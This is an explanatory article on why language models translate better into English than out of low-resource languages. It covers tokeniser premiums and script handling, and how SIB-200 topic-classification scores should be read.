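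The same study suggests a second explanation. Some small languages vary more in spelling and usage than large ones, relative to how much text a model has seen, so a request to translate into one of them is ambiguous. A model translating out of the language only needs to recognise each variant, but when translating into it, the model has to pick one, and the reference translation may use another. This would lower the score of even a good translation, so the metric is also partly responsible for the gap.

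When translating into English, the model also benefits from its ability to write English well. If it recognises the words for insects, wings and hiding in a Tigrinya sentence, it can often guess the rest and write a fluent translation. When translating from English, it understands the source, but that does not help it find the right Tigrinya verb form. Models are trained on far more text in English than in low-resource languages. In Bloomz, an open multilingual model from 2022, English made up 30% of the training data, Tamil 0.5% and Gujarati 0.07%.

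Writing also leaves more room for mistakes than reading. A model writes one token at a time, and rare words tend to consist of many tokens. If it picks the right token 95% of the time, it gets a one-token word right 95% of the time but a six-token word only 74% of the time. After a wrong token, it predicts the next one from text that includes the mistake. When reading, the model has the whole sentence as input and can often translate it correctly even if it contains an ending the model hasn't learned.

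Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for signs of this in 15 models and 22 language pairs, using 3,000 sentences per pair, none from FLORES. They measured the token activation rate, which is the share of a tokeniser's tokens that appear at least once in a sample of a language. With one Qwen3 tokeniser, the Arabic sample used 2,469 of 151,669 tokens, a rate of 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had very low rates in nearly all models, and pairs that included them had lower COMET scores. The correlation between a pair's combined rate and its COMET score was 0.32 for one version of DeepSeek and between 0.47 and 0.72 for every other model.

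The rate is a rough, indirect measure of how much of a language the model has seen. In Bloomz, Gujarati has a rate of 2.3% and Arabic 2.6%, although the training data contained over 60 times as much Arabic as Gujarati. Qian and Scherrer tested Khmer only as a source language, so their results explain poor low-resource translation in general better than they explain the gap between directions.

Their clearest evidence on direction comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models wrote somewhat longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate (a correlation of −0.26). For a small Qwen3 model, the language pairs with longer reasoning tended to have larger COMET gains over the version without reasoning (0.79), but for DeepSeek-V3.2 they had smaller gains (−0.98). Longer reasoning is therefore not a dependable way to close the gap.

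*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) attributes the failure to a late stage of the process, when the model has already determined what to express but fails to translate it internally into the target language. Part of the evidence comes from reading words out of the model's intermediate layers and using software to identify their language. The software was right about 80% of the time in a manual check.

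### Wrong languages and empty replies

Sometimes the model does not write the requested language. In the LingBench++ test, Gemini returned 80 empty replies, 73 of them when translating out of English. Fifty-six of the 80 involved languages in class 0, and none involved a language above class 2. For Kabiyé, the model gave no answer to seven of the ten English sentences but produced an English translation, good or bad, for all ten Kabiyé sentences. A filter or a technical fault can also cause an empty reply, but it would be odd for either to affect mainly the languages with the least data. Lian and colleagues scored only the non-empty replies, so the averages for translation out of English are, if anything, too high.

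Some languages, such as Kikuyu at 5.6 and Bambara at 2.1, scored very low even though few or none of the replies were empty. Even mismatched sentences in the same language usually score higher than that, so the model may have written in another language or repeated itself in a loop. With only ten sentences, one such loop can ruin the pooled score. Suppose ten translations of 100 characters each share half their characters with the reference, for a score of 50. If one of them becomes a useless loop of 20,000 characters, the score for all ten drops to about 9.

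When a model answers in the wrong language, it often uses a larger, related one. In the Romansh study, Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled to produce a specific variety, such as Sutsilvan or Puter, on request. Some newer Gemini versions mix up the varieties less but still strongly favour the better-resourced ones, especially the standard written form, Rumantsch Grischun. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that spelling mistakes and other errors in the prompt make models more likely to answer in the wrong language.

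Such failures also occur in larger languages. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), the translation model LLaMAX failed to produce Turkish or Japanese for more than 99% of the English sentences. Another, GemmaX2, failed on over 70% of the sentences for Japanese, Czech and Turkish. When they failed, the models usually wrote in the wrong language or copied the English unchanged. Because these languages have so much data, the cause is more likely to be how the models were trained or prompted than a lack of knowledge.

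As at WMT25, learned metrics did not always detect this. GemmaX2 had the best score in that study on a reference-free metric, and COMET may give Russian output a high score when Ukrainian was requested. chrF is stricter, but it also gives partial credit because closely related languages share many letter sequences.

A direct check needs language-identification software, which makes mistakes. In an audit for *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), the program GlotLID gave the exact language code for 81% of 2,010 samples in 201 languages and reached no decision on 9%. In a related check, it did no worse on the least-resourced languages (class 0), getting 90% correct. Still, a reported wrong-language rate of a few percent may be entirely due to software error.

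### How training data can tip the balance

Training can also create a gap, or turn it around. Good human translations are scarce for most low-resource languages, so developers often fine-tune on parallel sets such as the FLORES dev split and use every sentence pair in both directions. Luo and colleagues did this with Qwen3 and found that translation out of English improved while translation into English got worse. These are their COMET averages for low-resource languages with the 4-billion-parameter model:

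| Training | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning on all pairs, both ways | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuning with 5% of the into-English pairs | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| The same, after continual pretraining | 87.1 | 86.0 |

One proposed explanation is that the English sentences repeat in the training data. In a parallel set with 50 languages, each English sentence is the correct answer to 50 different inputs. The model can do well in training by memorizing the English sentences and choosing one based on a few cues in the source. This shortcut isn't available when translating out of English, because every target sentence is different.

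Replacing the repeated into-English pairs with other sentences prevented the drop, so translating into English was not the difficulty in itself. Performance was best with about 5% of the repeated pairs kept, and it fell as more were added. The drop grew with the number of languages and also appeared in Llama and Gemma models. An earlier study attributed the same drop to too many languages sharing one model's limited capacity, but repetition better explains the result of the replacement test.

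Other training methods can also affect the two directions differently. On FLORES-200, the back-translation method in *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) usually improved translation into the low-resource language, but it lowered scores for translation into English on one learned metric in nine of twelve cases.

### Does a good score into English prove understanding?

A high score is decent evidence that the model understood the source, but a middling one is not. For example, one FLORES sentence is "In Berlin, police estimated 6,500 protestors." A model that recognised the name, the number and the words for police and protestors, but guessed "arrested" for the verb, would get the central fact wrong and still score 50 BLEU, because every other word matches.

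Fluency in English makes such guesses hard to spot. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, several models invented content when translating from Dinka and Kanuri. Some of the English had nothing to do with the source, some was on the right topic but otherwise unrelated, and some was based on a single key word. Scores for these languages were around 10 BLEU, low enough to signal a problem. But Gemini reached 21 BLEU and 42 chrF++ from Nigerian Fulfulde, and its translations were still too poor to use. Its 39 chrF from Kabiyé in the LingBench++ test therefore doesn't show that those translations were usable.

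The repetition problem has the same symptom. One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a Chinese sentence about mice that used to be diabetic. The model's English translation was grammatical and close to the reference, but it meant that the mice had never had diabetes.

A third possible reason is memorisation. The references for translation into English are the original web sentences, which a model may well have seen in training. If it recognises a passage from a few names, it can reproduce the original wording. It is less likely to have seen the Tigrinya references, which exist only in the test set, so memorisation would widen the gap between the two directions.

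Good guessing could not easily get a model to 75 chrF on all 1,012 devtest sentences unless it had memorised a great many of them. When the score is between about 20 and 50, readers cannot tell from it alone whether the model partly understood the source or guessed well. One way to find out is to change a number or add a "not" in some source sentences and see whether the English changes too.

### Current models and progress over time

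*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public dashboard that tracks models in up to 200 languages. Every day, a program looks up the latest popular models and runs them on FLORES+ translation, SIB-200 and tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. It uses spBLEU to score translation from and into each language separately. It rescales and averages the results of all tasks into one proficiency score per model and language.

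The dashboard's progress chart shows the best score any model had reached by each date. In July 2025, Google's models were in the lead, but on FLORES+ translation, Google's dedicated translation service still did better than any general language model. The line cannot fall, and it can rise when models improve at mathematics even if they write Wolof no better. Each model also answers only ten items per task and language, so the best score for a single language may be partly luck. The separate translation scores are more useful for tracking the gap between translating into and out of a language.

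*Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (August 2026) compares open translation models on FLORES+. Among the existing models, the 9-billion-parameter GemmaX2 has the highest spBLEU between Chinese and Arabic in both directions. On the learned metric XCOMET, the largest version of Google's TranslateGemma scores highest into Arabic, and Tencent's HY-MT2 scores highest into Chinese. Which direction looks easier also depends on the metric. TranslateGemma's spBLEU is higher into Chinese (28.9, against 23.9 into Arabic), but its XCOMET is higher into Arabic (92.2, against 88.6 into Chinese).

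Newer general models still have trouble with the least-resourced languages, at least outside FLORES. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (April 2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on high-resource series, 89.9 on medium-resource ones and 75.4 on those with African and South American languages. The next-best model on the last group, a large Qwen3.5, scored 43.7. A model can make errors when it writes a language or when it reads it back, so these scores do not show how much of the drop comes from writing.

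## How do tokenisation and script affect the scores?

Most tokenisers split a Khmer or Odia sentence into more tokens than the same sentence in English, which makes the text slower and more expensive to process. The extra tokens may also lower a model's scores, but this is harder to establish because the languages that need the most tokens usually also have the least training text.

### How a tokeniser learns its pieces

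Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* gives "she shakes shoes" as a toy sample. In this table, a dot stands for a space.

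| Step | Most frequent pair | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | s h e · s h a k e s · s h o e s | 16 |
| 1 | s + h (3 times) | sh e · sh a k e s · sh o e s | 13 |
| 2 | · + sh (twice) | sh e ·sh a k e s ·sh o e s | 11 |
| 3 | e + s (twice) | sh e ·sh a k es ·sh o es | 9 |

The tokeniser then applies these merges, in the same order, to any new text. After a space, "shoes" takes three tokens and the Swahili word *shule* (school) takes four. *Shule* would take more if it didn't start with an English letter pair. Real tokenisers learn 100,000 merges or more, but when most of the sample is English, most of the merges produce pieces of English words.

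### What happens to a rare script

The letters *u* and *l* do not occur in the toy sample, so the tokeniser also needs a way to represent characters that were missing from its sample. Many tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, because computers store all text as bytes and a byte has only 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Arabic letter takes two, and a letter in Devanagari, Khmer, Odia or the Ethiopic script of Tigrinya takes three. If the sample contained little Tigrinya, BPE never merges those bytes, and each letter can become three tokens, which is called byte fallback.

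The first sentence of Belebele's insect passage, "Insects were the first animals to take to the air", has ten words and a full stop, so a tokeniser with a token for every word uses 11 tokens. The Tigrinya version has 24 Ethiopic characters and six spaces, which take up 78 bytes. If the tokeniser falls back to one token per byte for the whole sentence, it uses 78 tokens, about seven times as many as for the English.

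Many tokenisers also split text into words before BPE starts, so that no token can span two words. GPT-2's rule treated a word as an unbroken run of letters. In most Indian and Southeast Asian scripts, vowels are usually written as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, classes many of these signs as marks instead of letters. The word *nepālī* in Devanagari has three consonants and three vowel signs, so the rule splits it into six pieces. BPE merges only within a piece, so it can't rejoin them.

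*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) compares pairs of tokenisers that differed only in whether they treated vowel signs as part of the word. On the FLORES-200 devtest, Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word under the old rule, which did not, and 1.58 under the new one, which did. Tamil took 6.85 and 1.77. Raising the Nepali share of the tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95% changed the count by only 1.7% under the old rule, compared with 33.9% under the new one. A developer who collects more Nepali text to lower a high count may therefore gain almost nothing. GPT-4o's tokeniser does not use the old rule, but Regmi and colleagues found it in 63% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

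### The token premium

The token premium is the number of tokens a tokeniser needs for a text in one language divided by the number for the same text in English. FLORES suits this measurement because its sentences are parallel. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's tokeniser uses an average of 26 tokens per sentence for the English text in FLORES-200, about 47 for Mizo, a language of northeast India written in Latin letters, and about 131 for Odia. The premiums are therefore 1.8 for Mizo and 5.0 for Odia.

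| Language (script) | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (Latin) | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian (Armenian) | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Shan (Burmese) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |
| Mizo (Latin) | | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Odia (Odia) | | 12.48 | 5.01 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | | 12.76 | 13.72 |

The first five rows come from *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* and the last three from Arimbur and colleagues. The two papers calculate the average slightly differently, but their figures for Hindi agree to within 0.05.

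GPT-4o's larger vocabulary removed most of the extra tokens for Hindi, Bengali and Armenian. It helped Shan much less, and Santali needed slightly more tokens than before. OpenAI's tokeniser library assigns the same tokeniser to GPT-5, so these figures apply to it too. DeepSeek's V4 models split text the same way as V3, with premiums of 5.6 for Odia and 6.4 for Santali. Claude and Gemini have no public tokeniser to measure. The newest tokeniser from the Indian company Sarvam shows that lower premiums are possible, with 2.5 or less for all 25 Indian language and script pairs in FLORES-200.

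Some very low premiums are misleading. The tokeniser of multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model, has a premium of 0.49 for Shan, meaning it uses about half as many tokens for Shan as for English. This is probably because it replaces whole words it cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, so the model gets no information about which words they were.

### Latin letters do not remove the cost

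Mizo text takes 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as the same text in English under all nine tokenisers that Arimbur and colleagues tested. They attribute this to how little Mizo there is on the web. Yoruba can take even more. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short explanations of Python errors into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the ratio to English was 2.37 for Yoruba, 2.09 for Tamil and 1.56 for Bengali. Yoruba marks tone with accents and puts dots under some letters, and tokenisers may have few tokens for these combinations. The Yoruba text was machine-translated, so its figure is less certain than those from FLORES. The order of the languages also depends on the tokeniser. With Qwen2.5's, the ratio is lower for Yoruba (3.18) than for Bengali (4.50).

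In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) found that Maltese, which is written in Latin letters like English, needs 3.1 tokens per word on SIB-200 sentences, about the same as Greek, while English needs 1.2. Tokens per word is a less fair measure than the premium, which compares the total tokens needed for the same text, because a language that packs more meaning into each word uses more tokens per word but fewer words.

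A shortage of data does not fully explain premiums either. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenisers covering 97 languages. Every language had the same amount of training text, yet tokenisers with the same vocabulary size still produced widely varying numbers of tokens for the same FLORES sentences. Enlarging every vocabulary equally did not close the gap, but choosing a different vocabulary size for each language reduced it considerably. Letting tokens run across spaces also reduced it considerably, because languages differ in how many spaces they use to say the same thing.

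Feeding the model raw bytes instead of merged tokens would still leave some languages with longer inputs than others. Burmese needs 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and Shan needs 3.9 times as many.

### How a premium could lower a score

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. Roy and colleagues estimate that a 128,000-token window holds only as much content in Yoruba as 54,000 tokens hold in English. This matters for long documents but rarely for these three benchmarks. A Belebele passage with its question and answers has about 109 words in English. The same text in Shan takes roughly 1,100 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, which fits easily in that model's window. With GPT-2's tokeniser it would take about 2,700, more than twice GPT-2's window.

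A limit on reply length is more likely to distort the scores. The average FLORES sentence in Santali takes about 358 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser. A cap of 256 tokens, which is generous for English, would cut off a correct Santali translation and lower its score.

Longer prompts also leave less room for worked examples, though SIB-200's sentences are short enough that the examples usually fit. Ovcharov tested seven models on SIB-200 in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech, with and without seven examples in the prompt. With the examples, one Nvidia model improved in all four languages, by 8 to 16 points, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got worse in all four, by 4 to 16 points. The effect depended mainly on the model. But the four languages need similar numbers of tokens, so we can't infer much about Santali from these results.

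Every extra token the model has to write is another chance to make a mistake, as in the earlier example of a six-token word. That calculation assumes all tokens are equally hard to predict, but some bytes are easier than others. Every Odia letter starts with the same byte, and the second byte has only two possible values, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the third. A model that has learned the script should rarely get the first two wrong, so a premium of 5 does not mean five times as many errors.

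Splitting may also make words harder to learn. A word with its own token has its own learned representation, but the model has to build a split word from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Llama 3.3's tokeniser splits the Ukrainian word for responsibility, *vidpovidalnist*, into four tokens, several of them recognisable parts of the word. Qwen3's splits it into nine, some of them single letters. Even the better tokenisers usually split words at points unrelated to meaning. Arimbur and colleagues compared tokenisers' splits with expert-checked divisions of Hindi and Marathi words, and for every tokeniser, at most 35% of the splits inside words fell between meaningful parts.

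### Does a high premium cause low scores?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects in 16 African languages. It fitted a separate line for each of the 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, and every line showed lower accuracy for languages that needed more tokens per word. The trend was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

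These are large drops, but languages with little training text also tend to get more tokens per word, and Lundin and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Factors other than the tokeniser also made a large difference in their results. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 use the same tokeniser, yet V3 averaged 54% on the African languages and R1, which has additional training in reasoning, averaged 67%.

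Bandarkar and colleagues came closer to isolating the tokeniser's effect by comparing XLM-R, the encoder behind COMET, with XLM-V on Belebele. XLM-V has a similar design but a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, and they describe the training data as the same. They report that the larger vocabulary is associated with better results in low-resource languages. After fine-tuning on English questions, XLM-V scored 57% in Haitian Creole and XLM-R scored 35%. In Guarani, the scores were 54% and 38%.

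This comparison may partly reflect differences in training data, because XLM-R's list of 100 training languages leaves out Haitian Creole and Guarani, and XLM-V may have been trained on text in them. In Khmer, Burmese and Odia, which XLM-R did cover, XLM-V was only 2 to 3 points better. Oromo is the best evidence for the vocabulary explanation, because XLM-R covered it too and XLM-V still scored 49% against XLM-R's 36%. XLM-V also has about twice as many parameters, nearly all of them in the larger vocabulary.

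Regmi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training small models, with 268 million parameters, on the same text with different tokenisers. With the same amount of computation, the model using the corrected word rule needed 4.4% fewer bits to predict unseen Nepali text than the model using the faulty rule. It still predicted better when both models read the same amount of text, even though the model using the faulty rule then used 1.59 times as much computation. A badly designed tokeniser can therefore make a model measurably worse at prediction, but a small improvement in prediction may not show up on a benchmark.

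Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 million sentences, about 90% of them English and the rest in ten languages used in Southeast Asia. They compared plain BPE with three alternatives:

- Parity-aware BPE chooses each merge to help whichever language is worst off at that point.
- MYTE gives short byte codes to meaningful parts of words.
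- Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses a small neural network to group bytes into patches of varying length.

After further training on translated sentence pairs, the models translated FLORES+ sentences. The table gives averages over the ten languages.

| Method | Token premium | Tokens for the same training text | BLEU out of English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BPE | 1.73 | 72 billion | 13.4 | 12.8 |
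| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 82 billion | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 269 billion | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| BLT | 2.87 | 42 billion | 10.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware BPE has a smaller premium than plain BPE but scored 2 points lower translating from English and 0.6 lower translating into it, which suggests that the premium itself does not lower translation scores. MYTE has almost the same premium as parity-aware BPE and scored highest in both directions. It treats languages more equally partly by using more tokens for English too, and it needs nearly four times as many tokens as plain BPE for the same text, so long sequences evidently did not prevent good translation here.

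They may even have helped, because the model does more computation per sentence. Training with MYTE took 300 hours, compared with 68 for plain BPE. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusions when every model trained on an equal number of tokens, so extra computation is probably not the whole explanation. MYTE was not better at everything. It scored 50.6% on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing gives 50%.

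Attempts to lower premiums have so far produced better evidence on token counts than on scores. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) describes a vocabulary design for low-resource languages that uses an average of 0.32 fewer tokens per word than an ordinary multilingual tokeniser. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* tries to reduce the premium in an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, without retraining it. The method adds a single token for each character that previously took several, and the simplest version represents the new token as the average of the old tokens' representations.

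Across 12 languages, the model's final internal state had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, where 1 means identical, but for Amharic it was only 0.62. Even a high similarity would not prove that the repair works, because a model can produce similar internal states for unrelated sentences. The experiment did not measure accuracy on any task.

On this evidence, a premium of 1.5 or 2 doesn't explain a low FLORES score well. How a tokeniser divides words seems to matter more than how many pieces it makes. It is unknown whether that still holds for Santali, which needs nearly 14 times as many tokens as English, because none of these training experiments included a language with a premium that high.

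### Native script or Latin letters

Many people type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, and Belebele includes romanised versions of five South Asian languages. Bandarkar and colleagues expected models to do better on these versions because tokenisers handle Latin text more efficiently and romanised words can share tokens with words in other languages. Each cell gives accuracy in the native script, then in Latin letters. Random guessing would score 25%.

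| Language | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) | Falcon (40B) | InfoXLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 49 / 52 | 53 / 49 | 27 / 40 | 60 / 50 |
| Urdu | 48 / 40 | 43 / 38 | 32 / 34 | 64 / 43 |
| Bengali | 44 / 35 | 39 / 30 | 23 / 32 | 63 / 37 |
| Nepali | 40 / 35 | 40 / 30 | 25 / 31 | 61 / 36 |
| Sinhala | 33 / 30 | 25 / 34 | 28 / 33 | 67 / 34 |

Apart from Falcon, the models scored higher in the native script than in the romanised one in 13 of 15 comparisons, the exceptions being GPT-3.5 in Hindi and Llama 2 in Sinhala. Llama 2 was at chance level in native Sinhala, and Falcon was close to it in most of the native scripts, so their scores could hardly fall in the romanised versions. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on a good deal of native-script text, even in languages the developers had not listed. The romanised versions may also be harder because people spell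 the same word in different ways when they type these languages in Latin letters.

GPT-3.5's accuracy can be compared with token counts because it uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4, for which Arimbur and colleagues measured the effect of romanisation. They used 10,000 Wikipedia extracts per language, romanised by native speakers. Romanised Bengali needed about a third as many tokens as Bengali script, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy was 9 points lower. Romanised Hindi needed 40% as many tokens as Devanagari, and accuracy was 3 points higher. The model's familiarity with the written form probably mattered more than the reduction in tokens.

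With newer tokenisers, romanising text often no longer saves tokens. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, romanised text took 90% to 110% as many tokens as the native script for ten of the 12 languages tested. Romanising still saved 30% for Punjabi and Sinhala. With Sarvam's newest tokeniser, romanised Bengali took 37% more tokens than the native script. These token counts don't measure whether today's models understand romanised text any better than GPT-3.5 did.

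A rare script can also stop a test from working at all. GPT-3.5 returned errors when it processed Shan and Odia characters, so Bandarkar and colleagues entered 25% for both languages when calculating its average. That figure is a placeholder and doesn't show that the model tried the questions and guessed.

### Different characters for the same word

Two pieces of text can look identical on screen but consist of different characters. In Yoruba, the letter *ọ* can be a single character or a plain *o* followed by a separate dot. The word *ọmọ* (child) has three characters in the first form and five in the second, and the two forms share only the *m*. A tokeniser may split them differently, and chrF++ would penalise a translation for using one form when the reference has the other.

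Unicode normalisation prevents this by converting text to a standard form. The usual choice, NFC, combines a letter and its mark into a single character where Unicode has one. Testers should apply the same form to the output and the reference before scoring.

Normalisation cannot restore characters that a tokeniser drops. Regmi and colleagues converted text to tokens and back, and found that the tokeniser of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model loses curly quotation marks, some dashes and the invisible characters that control how neighbouring letters join. In Nepali this affects 0.2% of characters, but the model cannot produce the lost characters even when the reference contains them.

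Normalisation does not remove spelling differences, such as the tone marks that Yoruba writers often leave out in everyday typing, or correct errors in the reference translation, like those in the South Azerbaijani part of FLORES+. These problems affect SIB-200 and Belebele less because the answer is a label or a letter, so unusual spelling can affect only the model's input.

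## What does a SIB-200 topic classification score measure?

A SIB-200 score is usually the percentage of 204 test sentences for which a model picks the topic that the annotators gave the English original. To do well, the model has to recognise enough words to tell roughly what a sentence is about. Its answers also have to match the annotators' choices in borderline cases and come in a form the scoring program can read, so a low score doesn't always mean the model failed to understand the language.

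### What guessing scores

The 204 test sentences are divided unevenly among seven topics: 51 are about science/technology, 40 about travel, 30 about politics, 25 about sports, 22 about health, 19 about entertainment and 17 about geography. Picking a label at random gives an accuracy of about 14%. Always answering "science/technology" gives 25%, so a score near 25% is no evidence of understanding.

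Some papers report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For a single topic, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the system's answers for that topic that are right, and R is the share of that topic's sentences that it labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the seven topics. A system that always answers "science/technology" has a P of 0.25 and an R of 1 for that topic, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Its F1 is zero for the other six, so its macro-F1 is 5.7%, although its accuracy is 25%.

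### Why even English scores stop short of 100%

The four annotators often disagreed. Adelani and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is how often two annotators agreed and C is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. They found a kappa of 0.44, which they call moderate. Judging by the final label counts, chance agreement would have been roughly 10% to 15%, so two annotators chose the same label for about half the sentences.

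That figure covers all 15 original categories. The sentences that remain in SIB-200 are probably clearer, because the group dropped or merged several overlapping categories. Fine-tuning the encoder XLM-R on the English data gave 82.3% with 14 labels and 92.5% with the final seven. But some labels still have the support of only two of the four annotators, which was enough when the other two disagreed with them and with each other.

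One of the disputed sentences was "The major organ of the circulatory system is the heart, which pumps the blood." Two annotators labelled it science and two labelled it health, so the lead annotator had to decide. If the final label was science, a model that answers "health" is marked wrong even though it understood the sentence. The same happens in Khmer and Zulu, because the sentence has the same label in every language. Ambiguous sentences like this lower a model's scores in all languages, which is a good reason to compare its score in a language with its score in English instead of with 100%.

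In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.6% in English without any examples, while a fine-tuned XLM-R scored 92.1%. XLM-R is a far weaker model, with only 550 million parameters, but it could learn how the annotators separated the topics from 701 labelled sentences. GPT-4 was given only the topic names, in a flawed prompt. Read literally, the prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether the text was "a piece of news regarding" a list of topics. It also listed science and technology separately, although SIB-200 treats them as one topic.

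Newer models do better, but they seem to reach a limit. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tests for African languages that was later extended to newer models, reports the best result from several prompts for each task. In the extended comparison, 11 of the 12 models scored between 82% and 90% on SIB-200 in English, though some were much stronger than others. About 90% may be close to the highest score a model can get without labelled examples.

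### How far counting words can get

Adelani and colleagues also trained a classifier, a small neural network whose only input is which words and short word sequences a sentence contains. It had no pretraining in any language. After training on 701 labelled sentences in a language, it averaged 62.8% across language families. The supervised task therefore requires little understanding. If "players" and "match" appear mostly in sports sentences, the classifier can label a new sentence correctly from those words alone.

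SIB-200 appears to split its data by sentence, so a test sentence can share names and unusual words with a training sentence from the same FLORES article. This overlap may also help a classifier.

The table compares this classifier with XLM-R and GPT-4. The XLM-R columns show accuracy after fine-tuning on sentences in the language itself and after fine-tuning on English only.

| Language | Word counts | XLM-R, trained in the language | XLM-R, trained in English | GPT-4, no examples |
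|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 76.6 |
| Khmer | 74.1 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 70.4 |
| Tigrinya | 57.0 | 67.7 | 49.1 | 37.1 |
| Yoruba | 62.6 | 49.6 | 33.6 | 40.5 |
| Nuer | 57.6 | 43.9 | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| Nko | 70.3 | 23.2 | 25.9 | 3.6 |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 71.7 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 1.2 |
| Santali | 55.6 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 0.0 |

XLM-R was trained on Khmer text, and it classifies Khmer sentences almost as well after fine-tuning on labelled English sentences alone as it does after fine-tuning on Khmer ones. It was not trained on Yoruba text, and it scores below the word-count classifier in Yoruba even after fine-tuning on Yoruba examples. A fine-tuned score of 60% in Yoruba would therefore not show whether a model knew the language before fine-tuning.

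A zero-shot score of 60% is better evidence of what the model already knows, because the model has no labelled Yoruba sentences to learn from. It must know some Yoruba words or recognise names and loanwords, but it may not need many of them. A model that confuses the winner of a match with the loser can still label the sentence as sports, but its translation would be wrong.

### From a model's reply to a label

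A fine-tuned classifier like XLM-R can only choose one of the seven labels. A general language model writes text, so a program has to turn that text into a label. One method is to search the reply for the name of a topic. Ovcharov, who tested SIB-200 in four Slavic languages, told the models to answer with only the English name of the topic. His program searched for that name anywhere in the reply. It also accepted the Ukrainian names, because some models answered in Ukrainian and their correct answers would otherwise have counted as wrong.

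Searching a reply for a label's name goes wrong when the reply names several labels. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) tested models on 75 SIB-200 sentences in Piedmontese, a language of northwest Italy, and three other languages. When the sentences were in French, EuroLLM, a small model built for European languages, often listed all the labels or wrote an overly long explanation. Its French results therefore partly measure how well it follows instructions.

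The other method is to calculate how likely the model is to write each of the seven labels after the prompt, and take the most likely one. This always produces a valid answer, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide in full. It can also favour short labels. Suppose the model gives "travel", a single token, a probability of 0.10. It gives "science" 0.30, then the slash 0.50 and "technology" 0.60, so the whole label has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.09. The program would therefore choose "travel", although the model was three times as likely to begin with "science". Only some programs correct for length.

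Prompts also differ in whether they list the topics. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, includes one form of SIB-200 that lists all seven topics and another that has the model complete the text with a topic, without a list. The second form is better suited to the probability method, because a free reply could name any topic. *FIN-bench-v2* provides five wordings of each form to measure how much the wording matters, and it uses all 1,004 sentences instead of the 204 in the test split.

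### What a score below chance means

GPT-4 probably scored zero in Santali because most of its replies contained no usable label. It may have answered "no" to the badly worded question, replied that it could not identify the text, or returned nothing. Random guessing would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting all 204 sentences wrong. GPT-4 scored below 14% in about 25 of the 205 languages, so a fair number of its scores may have this problem.

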